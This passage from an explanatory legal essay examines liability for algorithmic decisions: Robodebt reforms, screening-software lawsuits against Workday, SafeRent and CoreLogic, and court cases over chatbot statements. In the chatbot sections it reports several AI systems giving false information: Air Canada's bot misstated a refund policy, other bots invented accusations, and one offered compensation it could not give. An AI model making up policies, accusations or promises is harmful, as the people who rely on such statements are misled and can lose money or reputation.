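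Other recommendations addressed the concealment. Every proposal to Cabinet would have to state whether it needed new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. Departments would have to finalise a draft legal opinion within three months or record why they had not. Officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal would publish important first-level rulings. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle. It rejected the remaining proposal, which was to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents.

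The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that by 2026 the government had implemented the changes to Cabinet proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman, and thought them sufficient to prevent the same kind of corruption. Work on a framework for automated decisions has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in late 2024, and in March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

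Parliament has passed one narrower rule, in amendments to the Privacy Act. From December 10, 2026, agencies and many companies must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make significant decisions, and the kinds of decisions those are. The rule covers simple programs as well as machine learning. But Human Services could have complied by stating that it used tax records to identify overpayments, without mentioning that it divided annual income by 26.

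## Screening software for job applicants and tenants: Workday, SafeRent and CoreLogic

People who received Robodebt notices had one government to sue, but an applicant rejected for a job or apartment with the help of software usually faces two companies, the software vendor and the employer or landlord, and each can blame the other.

In 2016 Carmen Arroyo of Connecticut wanted a larger apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, checked him with a CoreLogic screening program and refused him. The leasing staff did not tell her why and sent her to CoreLogic for the report, according to the trial decision in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023). CoreLogic would not release it without paperwork she could not supply. When she complained to the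 state's human rights commission, WinnResidential answered that it did not know the facts behind the findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports, although its refusal letter had said that CoreLogic did not make the decision.

Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, takes the same position as CoreLogic, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" its accusers challenge. A vendor and its customer can each be partly right to deny responsibility, since the vendor may write the test and the customer may act on the result. If courts accept both denials in the same case, the applicant cannot hold either one liable.

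### Discrimination without intent

Arroyo and the job applicants suing Workday cannot easily show that anyone meant to exclude them because of ethnicity or age, so they rely on disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral practice is illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Courts have long applied the theory to employment, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) recounts.

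In a housing case, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the same interest and do less harm. Employment cases follow a similar pattern.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the software passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women on to a recruiter. That is 20% of the men and 12% of the women, so women advance at 60% of the men's rate. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. If the software marks people down for gaps in their work history, the employer might show that people with gaps tend to leave sooner. The women could reply that software that ignored gaps spent raising children would predict departures almost as well and exclude fewer women.

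Intent does not matter at any step, so a program's lack of prejudice is no defence. But the plaintiff needs to know which practice caused the disparity and whose practice it was.

### How a vendor can become an agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in California in 2023 but did not sue the employers that used its software. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and that all of them had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

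The federal laws Derek Mobley relied on forbid discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, then backed him.

In July 2024 Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally and rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that Workday could be one. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had given Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which they traditionally did themselves. It made no difference to her analysis that software did this work instead of a person.

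Under Lin's reading of agency, the agent is liable for its own conduct, unlike under vicarious liability, and the employer may be liable as well. Excluding vendors from the law could leave a gap. If a vendor secretly programmed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, its customers would have no discriminatory intent, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

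### The spreadsheet and the email service

Lin distinguished Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, from a spreadsheet or an email service, because an employer that uses those still chooses the candidates itself. Almost every company that supplies office software processes job applications in some way.

The distinction works well in simple cases. An employer that sorts a spreadsheet by graduation year and deletes the older half has chosen and applied the criterion itself, and the spreadsheet's maker has supplied only the sorting function. An email service that sends applications to a spam folder might keep people out of jobs, but the employer never asked it to judge candidates.

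The distinction between Workday's software and a spreadsheet is harder to apply when the employer supplies the rule and the software carries it out. If an employer tells Workday to reject everyone without a nursing licence, the program does the same job as a spreadsheet. If the program learns from past hires which résumés resemble those of successful applicants, the vendor has helped to decide what counts as a good candidate. Many products both apply employers' rules and learn from past hires. Spreadsheets can now also include an AI assistant that ranks the rows, and an employer who used one to choose whom to interview would be delegating much the same task as a Workday customer. A better test than the product's label is therefore whether the employer could state the reason for a rejection without asking the vendor.

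### Notice to other applicants

The federal age discrimination law lets people with similar claims join a single lawsuit, called a collective action. Unlike members of a class action, they take part only if they sign up. On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over (Northern District of California, 2025). She found that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. Whether that system disadvantaged people over 40 was a question common to all their claims.

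The law firm Proskauer's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* describes a collective believed to include millions of people. Lin rejected the group's size as an objection, writing that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", a line quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring tools can proceed as class action*. But the order was preliminary, and Workday could ask her to reverse it once the two sides had exchanged evidence.

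Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), from a law firm that defends employers, points out a weakness in the order. Lin briefly discussed the individual tools but mostly referred to an "AI recommendation system" that she did not define. If the tools work differently from one another, there may be no single policy for the court to evaluate.

### Workday in 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law lets only employees, not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had read the law that way, while a California district court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, according to HR Dive. Workday argued that the California ruling had been undermined by a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes. In February the charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, asked to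 file a brief supporting the applicants, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). The age claim survived Workday's challenge. People who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 had until March 7 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*, and more than 15,000 joined.

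Meanwhile Mobley had added three more plaintiffs, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin ruled on these additions on June 22. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe the outcome:

- **California law.** The claims survived, although applicants may live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.
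- **Disability.** Jill Hughes may argue that the software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them.
- **Race.** FaithLinh Rowe may not add a claim that the tools disadvantaged Asian Americans, because she had not asked permission to raise it.
- **Workday's own hiring.** The plaintiffs may not argue that Workday is liable as an employer for using these tools to choose its own staff, for the same reason.

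The California ruling matters most because the plaintiffs do not have to prove a case against each employer first. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court held that a company acting for an employer can be liable for its own part in discrimination. Applicants in other states may also be able to use the ruling against the many software companies with headquarters in California.

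In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). In two filings on November 10, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). If she agrees, the 15,000 people would have to sue individually (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026), and few would find that worth the cost.

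Workday argues that, on the facts, there is no common practice. It says that, of the three challenged features, Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the case.

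This is a serious objection, because the plaintiffs' declarations concern 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Even where a feature was on, its effect could vary with the job. Comparing applicants with a posting that asks for recent programming languages might disadvantage older people, while comparing them with a posting for a delivery driver might not.

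Workday also makes a weaker argument, that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. Suppose one employer rejects 95% of both younger and older applicants, and another rejects 95% of younger applicants and 98% of older ones. Older people rejected by either employer would report the same experience, but at the second they had less than half the younger applicants' chance of success. Detecting that difference requires the rejection rates for both age groups. Those rates may be unavailable, because Workday says the data exchanged in the lawsuit do not include age and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse it. A company that does not record applicants' ages has less evidence against it, whether or not its software treats them fairly.

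Lin is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software disadvantaged anyone.

### SafeRent's score

Tenant screening raises the same question under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids refusing to rent or "otherwise mak[ing] unavailable" a home because of race or certain other characteristics. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black security guard, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts. She had a voucher, a government subsidy that pays a large part of a poor tenant's rent, and references showing that she had paid her rent on time for more than 16 years. A program from SafeRent Solutions gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her. The building's management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

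Louis and other applicants sued SafeRent, alleging that its formula relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but ignored the value of vouchers, and that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants more than others. The omission matters because a voucher reduces the tenant's share of the rent. If the rent is $2,000 and the voucher covers $1,400, the tenant owes only $600, so a score built to predict whether she could pay $2,000 would exaggerate the risk.

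SafeRent responded that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the fair housing claim against it, and the company settled in November 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid about $2.3 million, split roughly evenly between the applicants and their lawyers' fees and costs. For five years it may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent expert has validated the scoring for fairness. Landlords can still see the underlying records, but they must evaluate those records themselves.

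The settlement changed the product nationwide, which a lawsuit against one landlord could not have done. It did not establish that vendors are liable, and no court ruled on whether the score was discriminatory.

### Why CoreLogic won

SafeRent Solutions was formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, which had screened Mikhail Arroyo. Its defence was much stronger in his case because the product used to screen him, CrimSAFE, did something different.

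CrimSAFE searches criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions and reports those that meet the landlord's criteria. The landlord chooses the types of offence, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. Under WinnResidential's settings, CrimSAFE picked up a shoplifting charge against Mikhail that was still pending in Pennsylvania. The report included instructions for the manager to check that the records applied to the applicant and to follow the building's own policies.

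CrimSAFE gives every user the full report by default, but WinnResidential had set it to hide the details from on-site staff. Executives feared that agents who earned commissions would let people in too readily. The leasing agent saw only "Record(s) Found" and told Arroyo that her son's application had failed. By changing this setting, the landlord had created a small accountability sink. Arroyo did not learn about the charge until December 2016, and she then got it dismissed. WinnResidential admitted Mikhail in June 2017, ten days after a hearing at the human rights commission and 14 months after refusing him.

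After a ten-day trial, the district court found in 2023 that CoreLogic had not made housing unavailable, because the landlord had decided which records mattered and what to do about them. CoreLogic's marketing had suggested a larger role. The company had called its screening business a "comprehensive leasing decision service", according to an earlier ruling, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center* (2020), and CrimSAFE's reports included a "lease decision". The Justice Department supported Arroyo on appeal in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

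On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit affirmed the result on the race and ethnicity claims in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), but for different reasons. The court held that the Fair Housing Act does not exempt vendors or any other kind of defendant. The plaintiff must show that the defendant directly caused the harm, meaning that the harm came at the first step after the defendant's conduct. CoreLogic had supplied a tool, and WinnResidential had then made several choices. It was not enough that CoreLogic could have foreseen a refusal. The judge in the case against Michigan's contractors had applied a looser test, under which foreseeability could be enough.

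Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which a biased person can be the cause of a decision that someone else formally makes without independent judgment. The judges rejected this argument because CoreLogic had provided accurate information according to WinnResidential's own criteria, but they left the theory available in principle. Louis described SafeRent as a vendor that writes the criteria, recommends "decline" and sells to landlords who say they cannot override the result, which is much closer to what the theory covers.

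| Tool | Who decides what counts against an applicant | Position of the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Email service or spreadsheet | The employer | Not an agent, on Lin's reasoning |
| CrimSAFE | The landlord, using the vendor's filters | Not liable under the Fair Housing Act |
| SafeRent score | The vendor's formula, according to the plaintiffs | Claim survived a motion to dismiss, then settled |
| Workday's features | Disputed | Claims survived motions to dismiss and remain undecided |

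Workday's argument that every customer configures its features resembles CoreLogic's successful defence, though the comparison is rough because housing and employment statutes are worded differently. Vendors have a clear incentive to give customers more settings, since a vendor can say it did not make the decisions those settings control. Customers may use the extra settings to exercise real control or may leave the defaults unchanged, so a court needs evidence of how customers use them.

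The Second Circuit also made such cases harder to bring by holding that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, the charity that had helped Arroyo, could not sue on its own behalf merely because it had spent money opposing CoreLogic's practices. The charity's claim concerned Black applicants and Arroyo's concerned Hispanic ones, so the court never considered on the merits whether CrimSAFE harmed Black applicants.

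### A defence for relying on someone else's algorithm

The federal housing department (HUD) once proposed to write one half of the two-way denial into its rules. HUD had set out the three-step test for disparate impact in 2013. In August 2019 it proposed three new defences for a landlord, lender or insurer accused of using a discriminatory model:

1. The inputs were not close substitutes for race or another protected characteristic, and the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk.
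2. A recognised third party that sets industry standards produced or distributed the model, the defendant had not determined its inputs or methods, and the defendant was using it as intended.
3. A neutral third party had examined the model and validated it.

The second defence would have let a landlord win without showing that the model was fair, or even that anybody had checked. HUD argued that plaintiffs should sue the company responsible for the model, because a win against one user would not stop the others from using it. The SafeRent settlement supports the practical part of this argument. But the defence would have protected the landlord even if the vendor could not be held liable. Under the Second Circuit's later reasoning, a vendor could argue that the landlord's decision came between its model and the harm, so the applicant could lose to both.

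The defence would also have favoured landlords who accepted a vendor's score without asking how it worked. WinnResidential probably would not have qualified, because it chose its own criteria.

HUD dropped the third-party defence from the final rule in September 2020. It kept a more general defence for practices intended to predict an outcome, if the prediction served a valid interest and the predicted outcome did not itself fall more heavily on the protected group. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that HUD returned to the 2013 version in 2023. That title is premature, because HUD published only a proposal to rescind on January 14, 2026.

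### Disparate impact in 2026

The January proposal would remove HUD's disparate-impact rules entirely and leave the subject to the courts. HUD (2026) argued that the rules presumed illegal discrimination from any difference in outcomes. That overstates the test, which also requires the plaintiff to prove causation and lets the defendant justify the practice. In August HUD proposed to remove similar provisions that apply to organisations it funds. It argued that the threat of liability pushes them to even out results by considering race, which the Constitution generally forbids. The concern is reasonable where an organisation simply adjusts its results to even them out, but less so where it removes a factor that predicts nothing useful. No final rule had appeared by late November.

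The proposals are part of a wider retreat from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move away from it in enforcing civil rights laws. The EEOC had already helped Mobley by citing guidance on AI in hiring that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for recipients of federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

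The statutes remain in force. Arroyo lost her disparate-impact claim because she could not prove causation, and a tenant with stronger evidence can still sue. But private plaintiffs now have to do more of the enforcement with less help. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 housing complaints handled by local nonprofits and the Justice Department in 2025, compared with 24,001 in 2024. The Alliance attributes much of the pressure on local groups to federal attempts to cut their funding, which forced some to close temporarily. The complaint counts are a poor measure of how much discrimination occurred, and they exclude HUD's own cases because HUD, for the first time since the reports began, refused to share them.

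Some states are moving the other way. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment, according to NFHA (2026). Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The law is close to the reverse of HUD's 2019 proposal, though an applicant still has to prove discrimination.

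### Who pays under the contract

A vendor and its customer can also agree on who will bear the cost of a lawsuit. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work as its manual describes. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses if someone else sues. Neither changes what the applicant can claim. She can sue whichever company broke the law, and the contract determines only whether that company can recover its costs from the other.

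A vendor's broad promise to indemnify its customers can be worth little if the contract caps the vendor's liability or excludes certain losses. Suppose an employer pays $100,000 a year for screening software, and the vendor promises to indemnify it for discrimination caused by the product but limits its total liability to one year's fees. If rejected applicants win $5 million, the vendor pays $100,000 and the employer pays the other $4.9 million. A vendor may also exclude losses that result from the customer's settings, or require the customer to indemnify the vendor for them. With CrimSAFE, such an exclusion would cover nearly all losses.

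A warranty can be similarly narrow, covering whether software matches its documentation but not whether using it is legal. FAST's promise to Michigan about its letter templates went further and covered compliance with the law.

Federal law limits what a company can recover without an indemnity clause. In 1981 the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* that an employer liable under the main employment discrimination statute has no right to make another responsible party contribute. Even an express clause may fail. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer shift the whole cost of violating housing and disability laws to its architect, reasoning that this would give developers less reason to comply. Other courts could treat software contracts differently, but an employer that relies on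 an indemnity for discrimination risks having a court refuse to enforce it.

Companies rarely publish these contracts, so it is hard to say how often vendors accept the risk. Fisher Phillips advises employers to audit their vendors and ask for documentation, which suggests that its lawyers do not expect the contract alone to protect employers. The few lawsuit outcomes are better evidence. SafeRent paid about $2.3 million over a score its formula produced. WinnResidential settled with Arroyo over criteria it had chosen, while CoreLogic defended itself for nearly eight years and ended up owing her nothing. Workday is paying to defend tools that hundreds of employers used, and those employers are not defendants.

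## The chatbot an airline tried to disown: Moffatt v. Air Canada

CoreLogic and the landlord that used its software could each say that the other had made the decision. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer about the airline's fares, Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot without blaming another company.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, as quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where Air Canada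 said the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly out and C$845.38 to fly back. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt applied on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline into February. After seeing a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, a representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon. Moffatt wanted C$880 and took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

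### "A separate legal entity"

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders present this as the airline's own argument in *AI and Liability* (2026), but it is Rivers's paraphrase. Air Canada's actual argument was broader, because it would also have covered mistakes by human staff.

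Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. If the argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had nobody to sue, since a chatbot has no money and cannot appear before a tribunal.

Nothing suggests that Air Canada installed the chatbot to avoid liability. An employee acknowledged the error after Moffatt sent proof, and the airline disowned the chatbot only when it faced a claim, so this was an ordinary denial of liability rather than agency laundering.

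### What Moffatt had to prove

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless false statements. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that relying on it caused a loss.

The duty of care followed from the relationship between a company and its customer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt could not have known. Rivers still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, because it could not explain why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Most people in the earlier cases struggled to find out what the software had done wrong, but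 Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer that anyone could compare with the web page.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for full fare. He calculated that the tickets should have cost C$979.48 with taxes and charges, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the payment to C$812.02. Rivers made two C$10 arithmetic errors, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the reduced fare to Toronto. Both reduced the damages, which should have been C$670.88.

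The decision has little formal weight. Business Law Today notes that it "is not a court decision", and other judges need not follow it. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and there was no oral hearing. In an email to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially. That criticism is fair, because Rivers did not discuss how a careful company would test a chatbot, and Air Canada barely argued its case. In a commentary with the same title, the lawyer Sookman (2024) considers the decision an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. The reasoning is persuasive mainly because it applies an ordinary principle, that a company is responsible for the refund policy it gives customers, as it would be if it printed the wrong one in a leaflet.

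### Contracts that machines make

Moffatt could perhaps also have argued that the chatbot's answer was part of the contract. More than twenty years earlier, American legislators had dealt with contracts made by machines, at a time when the usual example was a computer that reordered stock.

Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start or respond to transactions without human review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of it because, the drafters explained, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. An electronic record legally belongs to the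 person whose act produced it, and the drafters wrote that this includes acts by the person's electronic agent.

The drafters called an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own". They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might let such programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say whether the user of an autonomous program should still be bound by everything it does.

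Congress passed a parallel statute in 2000, now in the U.S. Code under *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. It prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute therefore leaves that attribution to other law.

The uniform act has different rules for different kinds of mistake:

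| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An individual slips when dealing with a company's machine | She types 1,000 instead of 100 and gets no chance to correct it | She can cancel if she reports the error promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them |
| A message changes in transit, and one side skipped an agreed check that would have caught it | An order for 100 arrives as an order for 1,000 | The side that used the check can cancel |
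| The machine itself makes an error | A program orders the wrong quantity | The contract and the general law of mistake decide |

A company cannot use its terms of service to remove the individual's right to cancel. But that right does little for someone whose own AI agent makes the mistake. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to buy two office chairs at $150 each, and it orders 20. The shop displays a confirmation screen, a safeguard the drafters recommended, and the agent clicks "confirm". The order counts as hers, and it comes to $3,000 instead of $300. She made no mistake herself in dealing with the shop's machine, so she must rely on the general law of mistake. That law is more likely to release her if the shop had reason to know something was wrong. An order for 2,000 chairs to a small flat would give the shop reason to know, but an order for 20 might not.

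### Harm to people outside the contract

These statutes concern transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. The uniform act's drafters described it as procedural and did not change the substance of contract law. Congress also left other legal rights and duties unchanged.

Suppose a shop's AI agent books a delivery and, while using the delivery firm's system, deletes another customer's booking, costing her $5,000. The statutes help the delivery firm hold the shop to its order, but they do not determine whether the shop must pay for the other customer's loss. She may have a claim against the delivery firm, but she has no contract with the shop, and the shop is not vicariously liable for a program as it would be for an employee. To recover from the shop, she would ordinarily have to prove that someone there was careless.

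A plaintiff could quote the drafters' comment that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, but that comment is about a law on transactions. Under negligence law, a driver does not have to pay for every accident involving her car. Statutes that bar defendants from blaming an "autonomous" AI remove an excuse, but the plaintiff may still have to prove fault.

Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it, just as a company answers for its human writers and representatives. This would help the customer who lost her booking, but it would also make careful deployers pay for errors they could not have prevented, as employers already do. In contract law, the comparison could help deployers, because a company is not always bound when a human agent exceeds his authority. They would have less room for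 that argument if the law treated the program as a tool.

### The clinic's chatbot and Google's summaries

The closest later parallel to Moffatt's case comes from Germany. Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, had a chatbot on its website that wrongly described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the company and has published the judgment. According to the judgment, the website itself had never made that claim.

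On May 12, 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's summary, says the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The dental news service ZWP online reports that the judges did not accept the chatbot as a "third party" from which the company could distance itself. Because the association wanted an order to stop, it did not have to find a patient who had lost money. DLA Piper (2026) sees the ruling as an early sign that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other website content. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

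Two weeks later a Munich court applied similar reasoning to Google in LG München I (2026). When someone typed a publisher's name into Google's search box, the site suggested adding the German word for "scam". Choosing this suggestion produced an "AI Overview", a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. The summary began with "yes", accused the publisher of dishonest practices, advised readers what to do about them, and linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The publisher complained on February 2, 2026, and a similar summary still appeared eight days later.

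German law generally makes a search engine liable for other people's web pages only after it learns of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its summary. The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with its sources. The judges also noted that the publisher could not sue the linked websites over claims they had never made. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publisher might have no remedy against anyone.

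The court granted most of the publisher's requests in an interim order that carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google announced that it would appeal, according to Security Management. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

A Berlin court reached a different result on June 1. A perfume brand complained that Google's AI Overviews named cheaper imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that the court did not consider this Google's own use of the trademarks, because the text reflected the ordinary search results and supported each statement with a link. The law firm thinks the two rulings are compatible. If so, a company becomes more responsible the more its software adds to what it found, and an invented accusation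 is the clearest example.

### When the company won

In 2025 a man named Liang asked a Chinese company's general-purpose chatbot about a university. It described a campus that did not exist and repeated the claim when he objected. It then offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

Liang lost in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) summarises the court's reasons. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make a binding promise. It was not the company's agent or messenger either, and nothing showed that the company had programmed it to offer compensation. Liang could not reasonably have relied on the offer. The court also rejected his claim over the false information, because he had suffered no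 actual harm and the company had taken reasonable care.

Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person. Rivers therefore attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada, while the Hangzhou court did not attribute its chatbot's promise to anyone. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou court relied partly on the fact that the developer had not authorised the system to speak for it. That part of the reasoning would be troubling if courts applied it widely, because Air Canada had not authorised its chatbot to invent a refund policy either.

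Reasonable reliance explains the two results better. A customer has good reason to believe an airline's chatbot about the airline's refunds, but little reason to believe that a company will pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a university. A call-centre worker who offered that sum would probably not bind the employer either.

OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 on similar grounds. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about firearms, and after several failed attempts it produced a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued, but the judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact (Loeb & Loeb, 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC*).

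Walters also argued that OpenAI was careless to release a program it knew would make things up. As Goldman (2025) explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the judge replied that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes, since finding them negligent on that basis would amount to strict liability. This is sound negligence law, but Walters also lacked evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and outsiders will often find such evidence hard to obtain.

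Another plaintiff got further in July 2026, when a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault from its chatbot Bard. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately biased the system against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot itself. Before any exchange of evidence, the judge would not rule out that the system could understand its own programming. The chatbot's claim is weak evidence, since the lawsuit is about its false statements. The ruling does not establish that Google is liable.

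### "AI can make mistakes"

Companies try to shift the risk of wrong answers to users through terms of service, which can exclude liability, and short notices that an answer may be wrong. The terms work as a contract, while a notice affects what a user can reasonably believe.

NCLC's *Challenging Electronic Assent*, a guide for consumer lawyers, says that a company relying on its terms has to prove that the user agreed to them. Troutman Pepper (2021) reports that a court enforced terms when the user had to click a button to agree, and that courts may refuse to enforce terms when a website does not make clear that the user is accepting a binding agreement. Courts have generally been unsympathetic to people who say the text was too hard to read on a phone.

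Air Canada said its published conditions protected it but did not give the tribunal a copy, so Rivers rejected the defence. Another lawyer on Hedley's mailing list asked whether such a term would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada, but Rivers did not decide that question.

Terms cannot bind people who never agreed to them, such as Walters or the Munich publisher, but a notice can still weaken their claims. OpenAI's warnings to its users helped its defense against Walters. ABA Journal reports that the judge also credited OpenAI with "extensive steps" to tell users about possible errors. In Hangzhou, prominent notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window helped show that the company had taken reasonable care.

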